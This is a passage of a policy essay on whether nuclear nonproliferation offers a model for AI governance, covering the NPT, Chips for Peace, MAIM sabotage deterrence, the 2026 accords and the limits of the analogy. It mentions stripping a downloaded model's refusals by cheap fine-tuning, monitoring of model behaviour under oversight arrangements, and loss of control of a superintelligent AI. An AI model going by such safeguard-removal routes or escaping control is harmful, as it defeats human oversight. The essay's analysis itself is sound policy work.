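The order of the steps was a large part of the problem. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its unfinished bomb project while the United States still had bombs and knew how to make more. Moscow instead proposed that the Americans destroy their weapons before controls began. A better sequence might not have saved the plan. In a memoir that Robichaud quotes, Andrei Gromyko, who put forward the Soviet counterproposal and later became foreign minister, wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first weapon in 1949, months after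 American intelligence had named mid-1953 as the most likely date.

By 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union both had large arsenals, and the NPT let them keep these while barring other states from building their own. The treaty placed the fewest demands on the two governments that could most easily have wrecked it, which made agreement possible but left the treaty unequal, and France, China, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa all stayed out at first. It also did little to restrain existing arsenals. When the Cold War ended, the United States and the Soviet Union still had about 57,000 nuclear weapons between them.

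The NPT was weak at first, and Robichaud compares the early treaty to a picket fence. India's nuclear test in 1974 led suppliers to list the equipment they would export only under IAEA safeguards, and the United States and others later backed the rules with sanctions. Negotiators of an AI agreement might do better to start with something modest that the leading states will sign and strengthen it later. But AI may advance too fast for this approach. The nuclear rules took about three decades to mature, and open-weight models now catch up with the best closed ones in months.

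### Sharing chips with those who hold back

Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) applies the treaty bargain to AI. It proposes that the United States and its allies share AI's benefits with states that accept common rules, and withhold chips from states that do not. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, the programme through which the United States began sharing civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s.

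In the two-state model, if the gain is g, a reward of s for holding back lowers the confidence a state needs in its rival to (1 + g − s) ÷ 2. With a gain of 1 and no reward, the state would have to be certain of its rival, so no inspection would persuade it. If members receive a reward of 0.6, the state needs to be only 70% sure.

The main objection is that s includes only what outsiders cannot get for themselves. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro without joining anything. China also makes its own chips, and each refusal to sell gives it a stronger reason to improve them. In November 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy under licence, because China was developing its own. According to AsiaOne, he also thought China was probably many years behind. If so, access to better chips will remain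 a valuable reward for some time, although Bessent helps run the restrictions and so has a reason to say they are working.

Atoms for Peace is a mixed precedent for a programme that shares AI chips, because it spread skills and equipment that brought more countries closer to a nuclear bomb. A member of such a programme could similarly train a prohibited model on chips it received for hospitals. Renting out computing power through a supervised data centre would be safer than shipping the chips.

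The plan suits countries that want computing power but have no chip industry. It offers much less to China, which would have to accept rules written mainly by its rivals. The Baruch Plan had the same weakness.

### Deterring rivals with sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect a rival power to join such a club and want to deter it instead. They apply nonproliferation to "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states.

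Hendrycks and colleagues' argument for deterrence starts with one state making a bid for superintelligence. If that state loses control of its AI, every country is in danger. If it keeps control, it may dominate the others. Either way, its rivals have a motive to stop it. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and go as far as bombing data centres. If every government expects this response, none has much to gain by trying. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and believe it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they recommend stating clearly what would provoke each response, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals see more of what happens inside them.

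Timing weakens the threat of sabotage as a deterrent. A state can retaliate after a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable. But it must sabotage a rival's AI project before the project succeeds, so it has to notice the project, judge how close it is to success, and act on that judgement. For example, a state that has a 20% chance each month of discovering a secret project and then needs a month to disrupt it would stop a twelve-month project 91% of the time (1 − 0.8¹¹) but a three-month project only 36% of the time (1 − 0.8²). If AI speeds up AI research, projects will get shorter and the threat less credible. A nervous government might then strike early on poor evidence, which could start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent.

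The largest projects need data centres that are hard to hide, and AI models have become much better at breaking into well-defended networks, so sabotage is probably easier than it was when the MAIM strategy came out in 2025. But Hendrycks and colleagues themselves count setting thresholds and watching rivals' projects among the "wicked" problems, which have no clear technical solution. MAIM could make an open race for dominance less attractive, but it would be reckless to depend on it against a secret one.

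One proposal for keeping advanced AI from terrorists relies on chip tracking, protected model weights and screening by AI companies. Its rationale is that every state has an interest in this, since terrorists could threaten any of them. That is plausible, but states have not yet turned this interest into shared rules. Chinese companies still publish strong open-weight models, and a terrorist who downloads one needs no smuggled chips or stolen weights and can avoid a company's screening. The proposal treats rival states and terrorists as separate problems, but this fails in practice because the United States cannot keep these models from terrorists without China's cooperation.

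### Diplomacy in December 2026

Governments have so far agreed to discuss AI but have accepted almost no limits on it. The NPT review conference in the spring did not address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026).

The "AI accord" that commentators were discussing in early November is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that President Trump signed on 29 September with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. It is not a treaty. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent outside auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the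 whole arrangement. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) gives the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". No other state is a party, so the accord cannot reassure China about American AI in the way an inspected agreement might. The outside audits could still be useful, since a future inspectorate would need auditors' findings, among other things.

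Mahmood objects that the accord leaves out autonomous weapons, and is also sceptical about a treaty with China. He says American officials want to extend their lead to as much as two years before negotiating, but that past agreements on strategic weapons came when the two sides were equal or when one had concluded that it could not win. American-Russian treaties such as New START set the same limits for both sides. The American officials hope China will conclude that it cannot win, and think tighter export controls could persuade it to settle early rather than accept worse terms later. The Baruch Plan is a reason not to count on this, because the Soviet Union chose to catch up even though the United States then had a complete monopoly on nuclear weapons.

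The US and Chinese governments have made some progress on managing crises. After a summit in Washington in September, they announced a regular dialogue on AI, due to meet by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the AI channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Such a channel does not require either side to give up any capability, which helps to explain why they could agree on it.

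After Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. His statement is an American account of the conversation, not an agreed text, and AsiaOne's report mentions no way to check compliance. Without one, each government would have to take the other's word that a person had approved an attack.

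Britain hopes to go further when it takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists its four aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and the public should have good reason to trust that AI serves beneficial purposes and stays out of the wrong hands. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the Miami summit.

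One advantage of the compact is that the United States and China both belong to the G20. As proposed, though, it sets no limit on what anyone may build and offers little in exchange for restraint, apart from the AI Security Institute's help with testing models. Many governments could sign it without giving up much. To get the United States or China to hold back a profitable model, Britain would have to add something each of them wants and a way for each to check that the other was holding back too.

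## Where the comparison with weapons proliferation holds and where it fails

A government that asks others to hold back on AI assumes that dangerous AI spreads much as weapons do, and that somebody can slow that spread. Many researchers dispute this. As Toner summarizes it, the usual reasoning is that AI is improving at coding and scientific research, that these skills could at some point make it much easier to hack infrastructure or release a new pathogen, and that enough people would try. Toner argues against this reasoning and would rather use the adaptation buffer to prepare.

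Those steps establish a danger. To conclude that governments should treat AI as a proliferation problem, one also has to believe most of the following:

1. A dangerous ability depends on inputs that somebody can withhold.
2. Outsiders can tell harmful use from peaceful use.
3. Crossing a threshold changes what an actor can do.
4. Outsiders can observe the spread.
5. Governments can make those who hold the technology restrict it.

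Being able to withhold the inputs matters more than being able to tell harmful use from peaceful use. Restriction is impossible if nobody can withhold the inputs, but a government that can't tell the uses apart can still restrict both, although it then loses much more of the benefit of peaceful use.

### Inputs that somebody can withhold

Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). A cartel works only while its members control something others can't get elsewhere, as nuclear suppliers did. In a paper for the Federation of American Scientists, the nuclear analyst Ankit Panda points out that only two isotopes, of two elements, are suitable for the core of a bomb.

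Horowitz and Kahn find nothing equivalent in AI. They grant that a few firms dominate chipmaking, but think Chinese companies could eventually catch up, partly because export controls give them a reason to. Smugglers already get chips past the controls, and better algorithms let each chip do more. They also argue that even perfect controls would achieve little if open models slightly behind the best are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, because states would then have little reason to hoard restricted chips.

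Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, reject most of the nuclear comparison but accept that an advanced model, like a bomb, needs finite physical inputs.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls delay competitors. That supports the weaker premise that someone can withhold the inputs to the newest models for a while. Nuclear export controls also only delayed some states, including Pakistan, which eventually got its centrifuges. But a competitor that catches up in AI can publish its model online for anyone to copy, which Pakistan could not do with a bomb.

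Attacks also require inputs besides the AI model. Someone who learns from a chatbot how to make a nerve agent still needs the chemicals, whereas a hacker needs little more than a computer. The comparison with weapons proliferation is therefore stronger for chemical and biological harm than for cyberattacks.

### Peaceful and harmful use

Horowitz and Kahn note that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, while people can use AI in almost any industry. Limits on AI would therefore affect far more harmless activity than limits on nuclear technology. Klyman and Piliero add that a country can run nuclear power stations without making bomb-grade uranium or separating plutonium, and that the United States seeks agreements with nearly 50 countries based on this distinction. They see no such line in AI, where a system that helps a chemist synthesise a drug might also help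 a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that safeguards inside the model can't fully prevent misuse. An attacker trying to break into a company might ask a model to search employees' social media profiles and then write one of them a persuasive email. A marketing department might ask for the same things. Only the attacker's own software, which combines the tasks, reveals the purpose. A company that sells access to the model may detect patterns across requests, such as thousands of similar ones from linked accounts, but it can't monitor an open model that the attacker runs at home.

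The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, replies that the line between peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology was never as clear as AI writers suppose. Most proliferation crises were disputes about where that line lay, and diplomats, lawyers and engineers had to negotiate it. The record supports Röhrlich. Klyman and Piliero write that reprocessing has no peaceful purpose, but France has reprocessed fuel for its power stations for decades. Iran still insists that its enrichment is peaceful.

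Nuclear negotiators, however, had something physical to measure. An inspector can measure how far a state has enriched its uranium without knowing why. An AI agreement could similarly restrict training above some amount of computing power, whatever its purpose, and accept that the rule will also restrict harmless projects.

Whether restricting AI is worthwhile depends on how rare and how bad the harmful uses are. Suppose, for illustration, that one use in 100,000 is harmful and the average harmless use is worth $1. A restriction that stopped every use would be worthwhile only if the average harmful use cost more than about $100,000. A scam email usually costs much less than that, and an engineered epidemic would cost vastly more. Restricting a few dangerous skills is therefore easier to justify than restricting AI in general.

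### Thresholds

A state either has a nuclear weapon or it does not, and even an old, crude one changes how other states treat that state. Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine, whose value grows with performance. They allow that superintelligence could be an exception if it gave its creator a lasting lead, but call the concept ambiguous and unproven. Panda warns that AI may never have a "Hiroshima moment", and that nobody can define a significant quantity of computing power the way physicists can for plutonium. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, adds that comparing AI to a sudden nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race dangerous.

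These are good objections to a single threshold for "dangerous AI". They are weaker against thresholds for particular abilities, because steady improvement in a skill can produce an abrupt change in what someone can do with it. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and fails if any step fails:

| Chance of success at each step | Chance that the whole attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 95% | 36% |
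| 99% | 82% |

Something similar happened on the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, where GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished. Horowitz and Kahn wrote in 2025, before AI models could do this. The difference between those two models would be close to binary for a criminal with no hacking skills, but gradual for an intelligence agency, because it could already break into such networks.

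The premise holds for a specific ability and a specific kind of actor. But each ability has its own threshold, and a regulator who sets a rule for one will soon have to consider the next.

### Observing the spread

Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, emphasise that nuclear materials give off measurable signatures, so inspectors can detect secret work from tiny traces. Software leaves no such traces, so they conclude that IAEA-style verification would not work for AI.

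Their comparison makes nuclear monitoring look more reliable than it was. They call IAEA safeguards extraordinarily successful, with Iraq in the late 1980s as the exception, but inspectors also missed secret facilities in Iran, Libya and Syria. Even a nuclear test could be hard to confirm. Panda recalls that American aircraft picked up radioactive particles from the first Soviet test in 1949, yet analysts disagreed about whether the particles came from a bomb. President Truman apparently doubted for years afterwards that the Soviet Union had a bomb.

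The comparison also treats AI as software alone, although AI depends on large data centres, which are visible and keep records of their work. Hatz cites Baker's argument that checking chips could make verification manageable. Such checks would work much better for the training of large models than for their use. When a company publishes a model's weights, the release is widely known within hours, but nobody can observe who runs the model afterwards or why.

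Observers also need to see different things under different agreements. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) complain that AI writers mix up two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA looks inside a state to establish that civilian material stays in civilian use. Arms control treaties let states check one another's compliance with specific limits, such as a number of missiles. The methods range from very intrusive inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty to remote sensors for the test ban.

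An AI agreement modeled on arms control could be quite narrow. Under the one Daley imagines, the United States and China could both keep developing AI, so inspectors would only have to find undeclared training runs above the agreed size. That would still be hard, but they would not have to prove that nobody anywhere was building a dangerous model.

### Making the holders restrict it

The American government built the first nuclear weapons and could keep the work secret, but private companies build most advanced AI. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models from firms in 2023 and two from governments. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable concluded that the American government cannot manage AI through central secrecy or direct control.

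Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds the nuclear comparison helpful for understanding this concentration of power in companies. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that others may later use to harm millions of people. Gibbons notes that members of Congress have tried to limit the president's authority, and that people have voiced similar worries about AI executives. Still, a government that wants to restrict the most advanced closed models can use ordinary law to regulate only a few companies.

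Rival governments are a bigger obstacle. The United States and the Soviet Union did form what Asterisk calls the "tacit partnership" that led to the NPT, but that treaty mainly restricted other states. Daley observes that some later arms agreements also relied on each side accepting that the other was its equal and could destroy it. A country that expects a small lead in AI to become permanent has no such reason to accept limits.

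Governments could also restrict too much. In a follow-up essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a government serious about nonproliferation would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to capable closed ones. They ask supporters where they would stop, and whether they would require approval for each new model or prevent researchers from moving abroad. Supporters should have to answer, though a law could meet part of the objection by naming the abilities that trigger a restriction and setting an expiry date. An expiry date suits these controls because they only delay proliferation.

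### Restriction or resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, a society's capacity to prevent shocks from causing harm and limit the harm they do cause. Against phishing, they recommend email filters, safer browsers and staff training rather than limits on what a model may write. Against biological attacks, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials. These measures work whether or not the attacker used AI.

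Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that restriction creates its own risks. If only a few companies can build advanced models, many applications will depend on the same ones, so a single flaw could affect them all. They compare this to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Fewer outside researchers could study the models, and a government that relied on secrecy would be poorly prepared if someone leaked the weights.

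The choice is partly a false one, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an attack with a restricted capability would cause 100 units of harm, and there is a 30% chance that the capability will escape and someone will use it this year. Preparation would reduce the harm to 40 units.

| | Expected loss while the restriction lasts | Loss from an attack after it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction alone | 0.3 × 100 = 30 | 100 |
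| Restriction and preparation | 0.3 × 40 = 12 | 40 |

Restricting access reduces losses while the restriction lasts, but preparation keeps reducing them afterwards, which matters a great deal when open models catch up in months. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access could help briefly, and they consider American chip controls a modest measure. They object to governments that restrict AI and neglect everything else.

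Recent cyberattacks give mixed support to the 2025 expectation that AI tools for finding software flaws would favour defenders. The rise in AI-driven attacks in late 2026 counts against it. But ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks that British officials had seen, and many organisations had not adopted it.

The weak point of resilience as a policy is that it requires hospitals, schools, power companies and many public agencies to act, whereas a government can restrict AI by giving orders to a few companies. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government has a poor record at the patient, ordinary policymaking this requires. They also concede in their first essay that nonproliferation might be necessary if superintelligence is coming, and that promoting open models could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Someone who thinks superintelligence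 is likely within a few years therefore has good reason to give restriction more weight than Kapoor and Narayanan do.

### Three hard cases

Frontier training runs, which produce the most advanced models, resemble nuclear proliferation most closely, and downloadable models resemble it least. Biological design tools, which are models that train on genetic or protein sequences and propose new ones, fall somewhere in between.

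| Premise | Frontier training run | Downloadable model | Biological design tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can withhold the inputs | Yes, for a time | Not after release | Partly, through data and laboratory materials |
| Outsiders can tell harmful use from peaceful use | No | No | Sometimes, when a user orders DNA |
| A threshold changes what an actor can do | For some abilities | For actors who lacked the ability | Only if design was the hard step |
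| Outsiders can observe the spread | If the run is large | The release, but not the use | The release and some DNA orders |
| Governments can make holders restrict it | Yes, if the leading states agree | Only before release | Partly, through developers and DNA suppliers |

The comparison with weapons proliferation fails on one point for frontier training runs, because nobody can tell from a model's training whether its owner will use it to cure diseases or attack power stations. A limit on these runs therefore has to cover both uses. The burden would be smaller than it sounds, because few organisations can afford such a run and everyone else could keep using existing models.

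Nearly all the premises fail for a downloadable model once its developer has published it. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay quoted by Gibbons, Panda and Christopher LaRoche write that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog" to such a release. Klyman and Piliero note that users can also remove a model's safeguards cheaply by training it a little further. Horowitz and Kahn play down the general concern, arguing that more physics PhDs would also help a country build weapons, yet nobody regulates degrees as weapons. But anyone can copy a model in hours and strip out its refusals, whereas a physicist takes years to train and can refuse to help. Any restriction has to come before publication, because afterwards analysis can only help defenders decide what to protect first.

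A narrow restriction on the biological tool would affect few harmless users, and the tool's designs are useless to an attacker who cannot make them. Screening DNA orders for known pathogens moves the control from the software to a physical product. But a good design tool might propose a dangerous sequence that resembles no known pathogen, which the screening could miss.

A compute threshold written for large language models could also miss such a tool. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, tried to address this by requiring reports on most models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but lowering the threshold to 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences. That thousandfold difference suggests that a single threshold would not work well for both kinds of model. The tool may still pose less risk than its abilities suggest if growing and spreading a pathogen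 is harder than designing one.

### Chemical, biological and cyber precedents

Nuclear weapons are only one of the precedents, and for some kinds of AI they are not the best one.

| Technology | What the rules mainly restrict | International inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Weapons, material and the plants that make it | Yes |
| Chemical | Weapons, with checks on listed chemicals and plants | Yes |
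| Biological | Weapons, but not peaceful research | No |
| Cyber | Some exports and some uses | No |

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows for peaceful use by banning toxic chemicals according to their purpose, since chlorine, for example, purifies drinking water but has also killed soldiers. Its inspectors concentrate on a list of the most worrying chemicals. A rule for biological design tools could work in much the same way. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union was able to run a huge secret weapons programme after joining it.

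The cyber precedents are the closest to downloadable models and the least encouraging for restriction. In the 1990s the American government treated encryption software much like a weapon, limiting its export and opening a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Kapoor and Narayanan recount how courts and officials eventually rolled back the limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The case shows how hard it is to contain software, but encryption mainly protects people, so it is a poor guide to whether to contain a model that can break into networks. Later export controls on spyware also had little visible effect.

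Klyman and Piliero conclude that governments can limit behaviour even when they cannot limit the technology. In 2015, for example, Presidents Obama and Xi pledged not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. The Incidents at Sea Agreement restrained how American and Soviet ships and aircraft behaved near one another and required warning of dangerous manoeuvres. Klyman and Piliero suggest a similar warning before large training runs. They also cite the Outer Space Treaty, which makes states responsible for what their companies do in space.

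Rules of behaviour work only if the other side cares about its reputation or fears retaliation. American officials accused China of breaking the hacking pledge within about three years. A terrorist group would not make such a pledge, so governments can only withhold the inputs and prepare for attacks.

### How the comparison can mislead

Officials often use nuclear history to call for speed instead. Gibbons notes that in 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race towards advanced AI, and that in 2025 the energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons thinks such analogies are misdirecting policy, and wants to give the government more time to deal with threats from AI.

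Hatz defends the comparison by arguing that much of its value does not depend on close similarity. Researchers can use concepts from nuclear history, such as deterrence, to describe how AI competition differs, and can draw warnings from events such as the failure of the Baruch Plan. Nuclear history also makes ambitious proposals, such as international control of a technology, seem less outlandish. Even finding that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is useful.

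Hatz is convincing about concepts and warnings. The comparison may make ambitious proposals seem less outlandish, but the example of the Manhattan Project does the same for an all-out race. Hatz and Gibbons can both be right, because the scholars Hatz reviewed mostly explain where the comparison fails, and a politician's slogan leaves that out.

### Methods that do not depend on nuclear institutions

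Daley calls the analogy between arms control and AI "methodological, not strategic". An analyst can ask the same questions about both: what inspectors have to observe, who has to reveal it, what else inspectors would learn by looking, and whether they would detect a violation in time. The analyst can ask these questions without assuming that an AI model is a kind of bomb or that states will create an IAEA for AI.

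The methods differ in how much they depend on the five premises. The hardest test is a model that anyone can download:

| Method | What it requires | Still useful for a downloadable model? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat, vulnerability and consequence | A named attacker and target | Yes |
| Uplift tests | Similar people with and without AI | Yes |
| Acquisition path analysis | A defined ability and a list of routes | Yes, mainly before release |
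| Analysis of motives | Evidence of what actors want | Yes |
| Chip and compute accounting | Something to count | Only for training its successors |
| Searches for hidden data centres | A visible footprint | Only for training its successors |
| Timing a theft | Weights that are still secret | No |

Critics of the nuclear model mostly want different institutions. Horowitz and Kahn prefer bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Afina and Lewis suggest a body like the US Food and Drug Administration to oversee the release of AI products, and one like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to assess the evidence. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

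All of these institutions would need some of the same methods. Before deciding whether a company may publish a biological design tool, for example, a regulator like the Food and Drug Administration would want an uplift test to show what the tool adds for a trained biologist. It would also want an analysis of other ways to get the same ability, because refusing permission achieves little if a comparable tool is already free to download.
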